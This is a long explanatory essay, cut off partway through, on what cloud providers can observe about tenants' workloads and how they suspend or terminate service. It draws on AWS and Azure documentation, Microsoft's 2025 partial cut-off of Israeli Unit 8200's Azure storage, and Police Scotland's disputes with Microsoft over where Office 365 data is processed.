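# Cloud providers' ability to cut off customers, and what they know about what runs on their servers

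## How a cloud is run, what its operator records, and how a customer is shut off

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage and networking over the internet. A cloud provider runs data centres full of servers and charges customers for how much capacity they use and for how long. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A customer is called a tenant because it normally shares the building, and often the server, with other customers. A workload is a job that a tenant runs on the provider's servers, such as serving a website or training an AI model.

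The most advanced AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them because building a data centre is so expensive. A fairly small number of cloud companies can therefore, in principle, stop a use of computing that a government or campaign group objects to. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that providers should act as intermediaries for AI regulation, much as banks do in policing money laundering. Providers would keep records, check who their customers are, and refuse service to rule-breakers. Whether this can work depends on how much a provider knows about a customer's work and what happens when it tries to shut the customer off.

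### The layers of a cloud

The lowest layer of a cloud consists of buildings, power, cooling, cables and servers. Servers for AI work contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. On most rented servers, the provider also runs a hypervisor, a program that splits one physical computer into several virtual machines and keeps the customers using them separate. In the simplest form of rental, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer is responsible for everything above that layer, including the operating system, programs and data. The customer's programs and data are called customer content, to distinguish them from the provider's own records about the customer.

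The control plane, which sits beside these layers, is the provider's management system. It creates machines, bills for them, suspends accounts and deletes resources. Engineers distinguish it from the data plane, where the actual work happens. For example, creating a virtual machine is a control-plane operation, while querying a database is a data-plane operation. The logging systems described in AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* and Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* both follow this division, which determines much of what anyone can later find out.

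### One server, from sign-up to deletion

Suppose a small company rents one server with eight GPUs from AWS for a month. AWS is a convenient example because it publishes its standard terms and technical documentation.

The company first opens an account. The customer agreement that AWS last updated in June 2026 requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment for this, but no statement of purpose. AWS then holds account information, which its *Data Privacy FAQs* define as details such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing data. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones, found that providers also commonly keep internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access. A customer who wants to hide can fake much of this information.

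Next the company orders a type of machine in a particular region of the world, through a web page or a short program. The control plane finds free hardware, starts the machine, gives the company access to it and records what happened. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every account has by default a record of the past 90 days of management events that nobody can alter. An investigator with access to that record could see which user created the server and when.

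The server may be virtual or bare. A virtual machine runs on the provider's hypervisor, from which the provider can take measurements without looking inside the machine. Such outside measurements are called telemetry. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists processor use, the number of bytes the machine reads from and writes to disk, and the bytes and packets it sends and receives, by default at five-minute intervals. For some GPU machines, it also lists power draw as a percentage of the maximum. A bare machine has no provider software beneath the customer's operating system, so the provider cannot take measurements from there, but it can still meter the electricity and network traffic.

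Then the customer logs in, installs its software and copies in its data. Outsiders care most about this step, but the default records contain almost nothing about it. They don't include program names, a description of the data, or its purpose. On AWS, even detailed figures on GPU use come from a monitoring agent that someone has to configure on the server itself, according to *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. The provider might notice that the machine drew near-maximum power for three weeks while exchanging little data with the internet, and guess that the customer was training a model. Researchers have tested how accurate such guesses can be.

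The provider bills the customer monthly. Eight GPUs running for 30 days come to 5,760 GPU-hours, and the provider also knows the chip model and the region. Heim and colleagues rate this billing data as very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify, which makes it the most dependable evidence a provider has. The provider can use it to calculate the most computation the customer could have done, but not what the computation was for. The limit is the same whether the company trained a model to read X-rays or to pick out faces in a crowd.

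Finally the company deletes the server, and the hardware goes back into the pool. On Azure, Microsoft also deletes entries in the activity log, which records management actions, after 90 days. That log is the only place that stores who created a given resource, so if nobody has exported the entries, investigators a year later may find the invoice but not the employee who placed the order. Providers presumably keep more records than they show customers. Heim and colleagues infer this from what billing and maintenance require, but no major provider has published in detail how it allocates and meters usage.

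### Logs that the customer switches on

The customer decides whether to have more revealing logs, which can record each request to a database, each retrieval of a stored secret, and each run of a small program.

All three large providers log administrative actions by default but leave most logging of activity inside a resource for the customer to turn on. AWS logs management events by default, but not data events. On Azure, Microsoft automatically collects the activity log and basic metrics, but customers have to turn on resource logs, which cover work inside a resource. On Google Cloud, administrative logs are always on and data access logs are off by default, except for the BigQuery database service, according to *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Customers also choose how long to keep logs. Google Cloud allows from one day to 3,650 days, and Microsoft allows up to 12 years for activity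 logs that a customer sends to its analysis service.

This arrangement exists because data-plane logs are bulky, storing them costs money, and most customers would rather not pay to record every read of every file. Google Cloud suggests leaving such logs out for projects still in development. This is a problem for anyone trying to reconstruct misuse, because the customer under suspicion chose whether the best evidence would exist. Any such logs are usually kept in storage the customer controls, and the provider would probably have to treat them with the same restraint as other customer content.

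### Four reasons for not knowing

When a provider pleads ignorance of a customer's work, it may mean any of four things, and they call for different remedies.

A provider may be unable to read a customer's data. Customers can encrypt files with keys that the provider never holds, and some providers have also locked themselves out of their own machines. AWS says that no person or system can log in to the host of its Nitro servers or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff who maintain the hardware use a small set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. As a result, AWS engineers cannot debug rare faults in place and must reproduce them with the customer on separate hardware. AWS's acceptance of this drawback makes its claim seem more credible to me, but AWS built the system, and customers have to trust its word that there is no other way in.

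A cloud provider may have promised not to look at what its customers store or run. In its standard agreement, AWS promises not to access or use customer content except as needed to run the service, comply with the law, or obey a binding government order. Elsewhere, AWS bars its staff from remotely accessing customer data except at a customer's request, to comply with the law, or to prevent fraud and abuse. That last exception gives AWS some room to investigate, at least in services where its systems can reach the data. These promises are policies, so the provider can change them, the customer can waive them, and a court can override them.

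The provider may not have recorded the activity, even though it or the customer could have kept a log. Turning on logging later captures only what happens from then on.

A cloud provider may also deal with a reseller, a company that buys cloud capacity and rents it to others. AWS forbids resale under its ordinary agreement, so resellers work under separate terms. Under a clause in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS can suspend the accounts that the final customer uses, but it sends notice to the reseller, which alone is responsible for telling the customer. AWS can thus switch off a machine without having a direct relationship with the person using it. A milder version of this indirect relationship arises whenever a tenant runs a service for the public. AWS holds the tenant responsible for everything its users do and requires it to suspend any user it finds breaking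 the rules.

A legislature can order providers to keep logs, make resellers identify their customers, or widen the exceptions to a privacy promise. None of these measures helps with data that a provider cannot decrypt, so it matters a great deal how common such data becomes.

### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network. To calculate with the data, a computer normally has to decrypt it into memory, where an operator with enough privileges could read it. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that keeps a workload encrypted in memory, under keys that the machine's operator does not have. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version, which combines Intel processors with NVIDIA's B200 chips.

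1. The provider starts a virtual machine in a special mode. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects tampering.
2. The GPUs start in a matching mode. The hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU, and the links among the GPUs.
3. The processor and the GPUs each produce a signed measurement, a kind of fingerprint of the software and settings they started with. The signatures trace back to the chip makers.
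4. The customer, or a service the customer trusts, checks those fingerprints against known good values. This check is attestation. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after it succeeds.
5. The customer then sends in its data and its model. Anything that has to pass through memory the operator can see, such as the staging area between processor and GPU, passes through in encrypted form.

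In the protected mode, the provider still owns the building and controls the power. It knows who rents the machine and for how long, and it can meter the traffic. It can also turn the machine off at any time, because the hardware protects secrecy and integrity but does not guarantee service. Power readings remain useful, because Asad and Grunseid found that the protected mode left energy use unchanged or slightly reduced it. But the provider loses some finer measurements, since NVIDIA disables detailed tracing of GPU activity in this mode to stop information leaking through the measuring tools.

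The slowdown used to be a good reason to expect few customers to use this protection. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without it on a single eight-GPU host. On a well-configured system, running a trained model lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Training across eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic among the chips. Poor configuration raised the loss for running a model to as much as 30 or 40%. They measured only one host, so training across thousands of servers could lose more, and they assumed the system was secure.

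*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's older H100 chip, says NVIDIA discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether the chip's confidential mode would withstand attack. Its findings cover only that chip. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode in production, and that the mode encrypted neither the chip's memory nor the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation added both kinds of encryption.

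Confidential computing could also help a provider or regulator learn more about a workload. A customer could use its attestation feature to prove one fact, such as that the workload ran a particular safety test, while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in production.

### Raw machines, whole clusters and hosted models

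How much a provider can see also depends on what it rents out.

| What the customer rents | What the provider can see without opening customer content | The narrowest thing it can shut off |
|---|---|---|
| A raw machine | Chip type, hours, power draw, volume of traffic | The machine, or the account |
| A whole cluster of servers | The same for every server, and the pattern of traffic among them | Some of the servers, or the account |
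| Calls to an AI model that the provider hosts | Which model, how many requests, how large they are | One customer's access to one model |

A cluster reveals more about its use than a single machine does, mostly because of its size. Very few customers want tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network, and those that do are probably training a large model. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect data on how servers in a cluster communicate and how busy the servers are, to improve their service. However, a provider may know that a customer is training something large without knowing what it is.

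With a hosted model, the provider runs the program itself. Its own software has to process the customer's questions, so it can read the text unless it has built the service to prevent that. When it does not know what customers send, this is mainly because of its promises and its decisions about what to store. The customer's own logs may still record little. AWS lists activity on models, prompts and sessions in Bedrock, its service for hosted AI models, among the data events that customers must switch on. But the provider knows which model it is serving and to whom, so it can withdraw that one service. It cannot do this on a raw machine, because it does not know which models are there.

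### From a quota to termination

A provider can restrict a customer long before ending the relationship, starting at sign-up. AWS chooses to ask for little at that stage, but Sinnet, which operates AWS's Beijing region, requires documents such as a business licence or a government-issued identity card, and may restrict or close the account of a customer who fails the check.

After accepting a customer, the provider can set quotas, which cap how many machines of a given type an account may run. A low quota on GPUs would prevent a company from training a large model without affecting its website. AWS forbids customers to use its services in ways meant to get around quotas. Heim and colleagues suggest related measures short of cutting a customer off, such as slowing its access or holding a suspicious job until someone has reviewed it, as a bank may hold a payment.

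The provider can also act against a single piece of content or a single service. AWS notifies the customer if it reasonably believes that particular content breaks the law or AWS's terms, which include the acceptable use policy (the part of a cloud contract that lists forbidden uses). If the customer does not deal with the content within two business days, AWS may remove it or block access to it.

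Suspension goes further, blocking access to some or all services, but it can be reversed. AWS may suspend a customer immediately on giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could expose AWS or anyone else to liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer for a material breach of the agreement, an unpaid bill, or the conduct of the customer's own users. The customer still owes any fees AWS bills during the suspension.

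Termination ends the contract, and AWS can do this for any reason with 30 days' notice. For 30 days after such a termination, AWS will not delete the customer's content and will let the customer retrieve it if they have paid what they owe. AWS can also terminate immediately, for instance when a breach cannot be remedied, or to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A customer terminated on those grounds has no contractual right to the 30-day retrieval period. The agreement therefore allows AWS to cut off a customer at a government's request, though it requires a legal obligation or a binding order before AWS gives a government the customer's content.

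### Why the command is easy and the decision is not

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account "highly feasible" and note that providers already do it widely. It is feasible because the provider's systems check the credentials customers use to reach their machines, and the machines are in the provider's building. The provider can stop a server through the same control plane that started it, without knowing what the server was doing.

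Issuing the command to cut off a customer is easy, but one difficulty is getting evidence of misuse. A provider that has only invoices and traffic volumes will seldom discover a forbidden use on its own, and it may have to act on a newspaper's reporting or a government's word.

AWS's standard terms exclude liability for lost profits and for services being unavailable, and in most cases cap its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A government or a very large company can negotiate different terms, including limits on the provider's right to suspend service. A court may order the provider to restore a service, a government may order it to withdraw one, and two countries may give opposite instructions.

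A hospital or a refinery may depend on one cloud for its whole operation, so a sudden suspension would hurt people who had no part in the offence. Thirty days is a short time for a large organisation to move its systems.

A customer who is cut off may also go elsewhere. Heim and colleagues worry that developers could split a training run among several providers or move their work to countries with looser rules. They also point out that many AI companies run their own data centres, where no independent provider can refuse them service. For customers with those options, a cut-off may mean only a few weeks of disruption and the expense of migrating.

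## Microsoft and the Israeli military's use of Azure, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD), which is in charge of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), with different results. In May Microsoft reported that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Three news organisations then published a detailed account of what one Israeli intelligence unit kept on Azure. In September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services, without having opened any of the ministry's files.

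### The review of May 2025

Microsoft's employees had been raising concerns about the company's work for Israel during the war in Gaza. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), of the Associated Press, reported a nearly 200-fold rise in the Israeli military's use of commercial AI. On 15 May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold cloud and AI services to the military during the war.

Microsoft (2025) said that it had reviewed the matter internally, hired an outside firm to find further facts, interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Gizmodo pointed out that Microsoft did not name the firm or give further details of the process. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had breached the terms.

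Microsoft acknowledged in its statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or the Israeli government's cloud operations under contracts with other providers (Israel's main contracts of this kind, known as Project Nimbus, are with Google and Amazon). Both limits concern computers that Microsoft does not run. Microsoft did not warn that its privacy promises also kept it from looking at what the ministry stored on Azure, so a reader could fairly have assumed that it knew what was on its own machines.

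The statement also says that in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages, beyond the ordinary commercial terms. Microsoft says it oversaw this work closely, approving some requests and refusing others. It could do so because the government had to ask for each kind of special help, whereas a customer with an ordinary subscription can store another thousand terabytes without asking.

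### What the journalists reported

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit, roughly the counterpart of the US National Security Agency. The +972 Magazine article, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained.

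According to the investigation, Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. The unit could keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects on its own servers, and began keeping the calls of millions with Azure. By early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and the unit were working together daily.

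The Guardian read the leaked documents as showing that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters equated this with roughly 200 million hours of audio. That works out at about 128 kilobits a second, more than a phone call needs, so the same space could hold many more hours of compressed speech. But +972 Magazine warned that nobody could tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft.

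Several Israeli sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour". The reporters say the unit stored millions of calls, but give no more exact figure. The Guardian reported that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. In documents from 2023, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

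The documents are good evidence of how much data there was, where it was stored and how close the business relationship was. The investigation relies more heavily on anonymous sources for what the files contained and how they were used. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped the army plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

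How much Microsoft's staff knew is disputed. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the project's purpose than the documents contain. The source said the executives were not supposed to hear exactly what the data was, but they did hear that Unit 8200 had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Some of the Microsoft engineers on the project had served in the unit.

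Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their phone conversations through its services. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity, and said Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

The IDF first said that its dealings with civilian companies were based on regulated and legally supervised agreements. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was working, or had worked, with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft reported seven weeks later.

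### Investigating from business records

Nine days after the articles appeared, Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. The company said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations" and that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit customers from using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

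On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, explained the review's method in a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the reviewers followed two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not open customers' content in this type of investigation. They therefore used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. Smith gave two examples, the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

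Neither Smith nor Microsoft has explained how the reviewers reached those findings from the records, but the general method is easy to reconstruct. The bill for storage shows how much data a ministry keeps in the Netherlands, and the bill for a hosted AI service shows which service it used and how much. If a provider charges for transcription by the hour of audio, the bill also shows that the customer is sending in recordings, and how many hours of them. Microsoft has not disclosed which AI services the unit used, though it lists language translation among those it sells to the ministry.

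An investigator can learn more from emails than from invoices because people sometimes write down what a project is for. If an engineer had written to a manager about a customer running out of room for its audio files, the investigator could connect that message to the storage bill. But emails contain only what staff knew and chose to write, and an employee who suspected that a project was secret would have had good reason to leave out its purpose.

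The reviewers could not tell from either kind of record whose voices were on a recording. Storing thousands of terabytes of drone footage would cost about the same as storing that much audio from intercepted calls. Microsoft's critics care most about the allegation that officers consulted the archive before airstrikes, and the reviewers could not have checked that from an invoice either.

Smith thanked the Guardian and said that its reports rested partly on people outside Microsoft who "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He did not mention encryption or missing logs, so Microsoft may have been able to read at least some of the files if it had been willing to break those commitments, though he did not say so. The journalists, who had made no such commitments, had talked to people who used the archive.

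The second review most likely found what the first had missed because the reviewers were now asking a question they could answer from Microsoft's records. Both reviews included a search of the company's own documents, and the invoices for Dutch storage presumably existed in May. But in May the reviewers were looking for evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, hundreds or thousands of miles from the servers. By August they had the name of a unit, a country, a type of file and a volume, along with a rule against mass surveillance that storage on that scale might break. Checking these details against the accounts is much easier than searching a defence ministry's entire business for unspecified harm.

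A less flattering explanation, which the public record doesn't rule out, is that Microsoft did not look very hard until press coverage forced it to. The company knew in May that Unit 8200 was a customer, and +972 Magazine says Microsoft's leadership had called the relationship a "powerful brand moment" for Azure.

### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft told Israel's Ministry of Defense (IMOD) that it would "cease and disable specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including particular cloud storage and AI services. An Azure subscription is a group of resources that the customer manages and pays for together, so Microsoft could disable those used by one unit without cutting off the rest of the ministry. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* that several accounts were blocked. Microsoft has not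 published how many subscriptions it disabled, how much data they held, or which AI services they included.

Smith wrote that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the reporting and was taking steps to ensure compliance. Several news reports credited the company with a firmer finding. The Associated Press story on SecurityWeek said a company review "had determined" that the military used its products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, and Globes wrote that Microsoft said the accounts had breached its terms of use. Smith's message contains neither statement.

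Microsoft says in its final summary that it invited the ministry's representatives to show that they had used the disabled services within its terms. Microsoft therefore acted on partial evidence and left the customer to clear itself. That seems sensible for a provider that has promised not to look at its customers' files, since the customer can always open them itself. But it would be hard on a customer with a legitimate reason to keep its files secret. Microsoft does not say whether the ministry accepted the invitation.

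Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry after the cut-off. Smith told staff that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. In 2026 the company listed software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation, among the things it provides to the ministry. Its May 2025 statement, issued before the cut-off, gave the same list.

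### Where the data went

The unit appears to have had plenty of warning. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, citing the Guardian, reported that a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data, and that the unit hastily moved it after the August articles. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither the IDF nor Amazon responded to requests for comment.

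The figures of 8,000 and 11,500 terabytes may both be correct. The 11,500 terabytes in the leaked documents cover all Israeli military data on the Dutch servers, and the 8,000 may be the surveillance project's share.

Fifty days passed between the first articles and the cut-off. Copying 8,000 terabytes takes about a week over a connection running steadily at 100 gigabits a second. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reported that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft acted. If they are right, the unit kept its recordings but could no longer store or process them on Microsoft's servers.

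The move to Amazon is less certain than the departure from Azure. The evidence for it comes from unnamed sources who described it as a possibility, and none of the parties has confirmed it. It is plausible, though, because +972 Magazine and Local Call had previously revealed that the army also stored internal military data on AWS, so the unit could have used a supplier the army already had.

Microsoft probably knows more about the data's removal from Azure than it has said. In its final summary, it writes that the ministry "apparently planned" to transfer the data to a competing cloud platform, citing public reporting at the time. But removing thousands of terabytes from an account would change the storage bill. Microsoft could probably tell from its own records whether the data had left before 25 September and on what date, though perhaps not where it went.

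Israeli officials played down the effect. One told CNN that the decision had not impaired the IDF's operational capabilities, according to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. An official would be unlikely to admit a serious loss, but the reported backup makes the claim easier to believe. So does the account of a source familiar with the project, who told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft's servers cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. However, Sariel had sought Microsoft's help because there was too much material for military servers alone, and if the unit had to rebuild its tools on another platform, that would take time even if no data were lost.

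Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, called the move unprecedented and wrote that it raised questions about the IDF's dependence on American technology companies. In 2022, lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that foreign courts might order restrictions on services to Israel under French and German laws on human rights in supply chains, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Microsoft instead relied on the terms of its own contract, and no court was involved.

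### The June 2026 summary and its five changes

Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. It contains the same facts Smith had already given about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Covington finished its work after September 2025, and Microsoft says the firm's factual findings did not change. The summary calls the September action a suspension, which leaves open the possibility of restoring service. It confirms that neither Covington nor the technical consultants opened the ministry's content.

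The new material is a list of five changes to Microsoft's procedures. Adelson (2026) reported in *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* (in Hebrew) that the changes would cover Microsoft's dealings with security bodies worldwide. Microsoft gives few details of any of the changes, so it is partly guesswork whether they would have exposed Unit 8200's archive sooner.

Microsoft is revising the review it carries out before signing national security deals. In late 2021 and early 2022, Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wanted a segregated area of Azure for a large share of its data. A competent reviewer would have asked then what kind of data it was. The unit might have refused to answer or described the project as a test of security, which is how Microsoft still describes its dealings with the unit. The check could therefore have led Microsoft to decline the work or attach conditions,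 but it would probably not have uncovered the recordings. Microsoft says it already had a pre-contract process, but does not say whether the Unit 8200 project went through it.

Some Microsoft employees outside the United States hold security clearances from the government customers they serve. They may learn what a project is for and be legally barred from telling headquarters. Microsoft says it will review how it manages clearances in certain countries and give employees clearer guidance, while continuing to obey local secrecy laws. If the account of what the Israeli subsidiary's executives heard is correct, this addresses a likely cause of the trouble in Israel. It would not have allowed employees to share what they were barred from disclosing. At best, Microsoft's managers would have realised that the people closest to the project could not report on it, and might have arranged other supervision.

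*Periodic policy reviews.* Microsoft plans to revisit its acceptable use and national security policies, and how it applies them, when a project grows in scope or outside events intervene. It is also reconsidering what should trigger extra checks in conflict zones. This measure had the best chance of working. The war that began in October 2023 would have been an obvious trigger, and by 2023 Microsoft knew that the unit's leaders hoped to increase their stored data tenfold. A reviewer who considered the customer's identity and its storage bill together would have had reason to ask questions nearly two years before the Guardian did. But Microsoft does not say that growth in metered use will count as a trigger. The review of May 2025 is also discouraging, because Microsoft conducted it during the war, with public allegations to guide it, and still reported no breach.

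*Guidance for employees.* Microsoft will give staff more training on what its policies forbid and when to escalate a question. An engineer who knew that Unit 8200 was uploading audio might not have known that the standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Training could have helped that engineer, but it would have done little to stop one who knew the terms and approved of the project.

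*Reporting channels.* Any Microsoft employee can now use Trusted Technology Review, a section of an internal website, to report concerns about how the company's technology is developed or used, anonymously if they wish. Smith announced it to staff in autumn 2025, and Microsoft will add it to annual training. The Guardian had internal documents about the relationship with Unit 8200, so someone with access to them must have thought the public should know about it. If that person had had a channel they trusted, the same information might have reached Microsoft's lawyers first. But they might not have trusted this one, since staff had already been complaining about the company's work for Israel, and Microsoft had answered in May that it found nothing wrong.

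All five changes concern what people at Microsoft ask, know and report. They do not include an automatic alert for unusual growth in a sensitive customer's storage, a right for an independent auditor to inspect a customer's use, or an exception to Microsoft's promise not to open customers' content. Microsoft would still depend on a conscientious employee, a candid customer or another leak to learn of misuse.

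### Objections to the partial cut-off

Human rights groups considered Microsoft's response largely insufficient. Amnesty International stressed that Microsoft had ended only some services and, by Microsoft's own account, still supplied the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. Human Rights Watch (2025) treated the archive of phone calls as part of Israel's surveillance of the entire Palestinian population, which it regards as instrumental in the crimes against humanity of apartheid and persecution. On that view, removing one archive from Azure leaves most of the problem unresolved.

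Microsoft says it acted where it had evidence. It treats cybersecurity as separate work and says it helps many governments protect their networks. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because ending every service would have penalised parts of the ministry that Microsoft had found nothing against, and might have weakened defences that civilians rely on.

Microsoft cannot check whether the military uses the remaining services in the same way. It did not open the files in the subscriptions it disabled, and it has not suggested that it opened the others. The same translation service can process procurement documents or transcripts of intercepted calls. Smith mentioned steps to ensure compliance but did not describe them. Unless those steps include a new source of information, Microsoft's confidence in the remaining contracts rests on much the same kind of evidence as its confidence in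 May 2025.

Outsiders also have little evidence for judging the investigation. In August 2025 Microsoft said it would publish the factual findings once the review was complete. It has released only a short summary in its own words, and Covington's report remains unpublished. Microsoft says it must protect customers' privacy. That is a fair reason to withhold the contents of customers' files, which nobody opened, but a weaker reason to withhold when the storage began to grow or which Microsoft managers knew about it. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can determine whether its staff knew as little as Microsoft maintains or as much as the Israeli intelligence source claimed.

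## Police Scotland and the question of where cloud data is processed

In the Israeli case, Microsoft could confirm that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands. Police Scotland, the national force, found it harder to learn where its own data would go. From October 2024, the force and its oversight body, the Scottish Police Authority, asked Microsoft in which countries it would handle police files in Office 365, Microsoft's online package of email, file storage and video meetings. Microsoft let them choose a country for storage but would not say where else its staff, subcontractors or machines might process the files.

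The exchange is unusually easy to follow because the Scottish Police Authority (2025) released its emails and risk assessments under freedom of information law.

### What the law required

The Authority's worries began with an earlier system for sharing digital evidence, which the company Axon hosted on Azure. Computer Weekly reported that the Authority had been emailing the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, about the system since summer 2022.

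Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 governs data that police bodies process for law enforcement. Under section 59, a police body may use a contractor only if it guarantees processing that meets Part 3's requirements. Their contract must prohibit the contractor from sending data abroad unless the police body has instructed it to make that particular transfer. Other sections restrict who may receive the data and require the police body to record each transfer's date, recipient, reason and a description of the data sent, which it cannot do for transfers it does not know about.

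Microsoft, however, said in a November 2023 email about Azure that under its standard terms customers authorise transfers by accepting its data processing agreement. It said that asking for consent case by case would be "impossible to operationalise". The Scottish Police Authority published the email in *FOI 2024/25-006* (2024).

The ICO read the law more permissively than the Authority did. In April 2024 it advised that police could use cloud providers that process data abroad if appropriate protections were in place, and that certain standard contract terms could provide those protections. Owen Sayers, a security consultant who has worked on national policing systems, told Computer Weekly that this advice wrongly applies the general data protection rules instead of the stricter police ones. Even under the ICO's reading, the police had to assess the risk. If they could not identify which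 subcontractors would handle their data, the ICO told them to assume that every one on Microsoft's list would.

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, then relaxed the rules. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft refuses to divulge data flows to Police Scotland*, police bodies no longer have to assess whether such a transfer is suitable or report it to the regulator. The Authority had asked in its assessment why the government wanted to change the text if the transfers were already legal.

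### One witness statement in Office 365

Data residency means keeping data in a chosen country. Cloud customers usually arrange it by selecting a region, and the Authority selected the UK. Microsoft did not give the police a map of the route a file takes, so the route has to be worked out from the services the Authority listed and Microsoft's description of each.

Suppose a witness emails a statement to an employee of the Authority. Before opening her mailbox, the employee signs in through an identity service from SailPoint, which runs on a second cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. SailPoint holds the employee's name and access rights, but not the statement. It keeps its backups in the UK but may move the data to Dublin if an incident affects the UK.

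Microsoft stores the statement in the UK, as the region setting requires, and encrypts it with keys that Microsoft holds. It also keeps spare copies away from the main equipment. On Azure, it may copy data between London and Cardiff, but a few services not tied to a region may store backups elsewhere.

Security software must read the attachment to check it for malicious code. The Authority's assessment names Microsoft's scanning product but not the country where it runs. The data may also cross a border on its way to the employee's screen. Microsoft says its network routes sometimes cross borders, with the data encrypted. Microsoft's list of subcontractors includes Akamai, a US company that delivers content through servers around the world and may handle customers' data.

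Using the file leaves traces in Microsoft's system logs. Microsoft says it pseudonymises personal data in those logs by masking or replacing identifying details. If the employee saves the statement to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, the US analytics company Scuba may receive pseudonymised data about how she uses it.

Finally, suppose her mailbox fails at three in the morning. Microsoft runs "follow the sun" support, in which engineers in a time zone where it is daytime deal with the fault. An engineer abroad could then get access to a statement stored only on a British disk. The Authority could switch on Lockbox, a feature that makes engineers ask the customer's permission first, but repairs would be slower. Microsoft also refused to let the police vet its staff.

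On Azure, Microsoft offered the police a contract amendment promising to process data in the UK as well as store it there, except for network routes, remote access that the customer authorises, and services without a region. According to an email that the ICO (2024) released, the Authority then thought the problem on Azure was "manageable", although each customer would have to ask for the same amendment. Microsoft later told Computer Weekly that it had made no commitment that changed how Azure ran (*Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data*).

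Microsoft said it could not give the same guarantee for Office 365. An Azure customer can avoid the services that send data abroad, but an Office 365 customer rents a finished product, and Microsoft decides which components and subcontractors it needs.

### Eight months of questions

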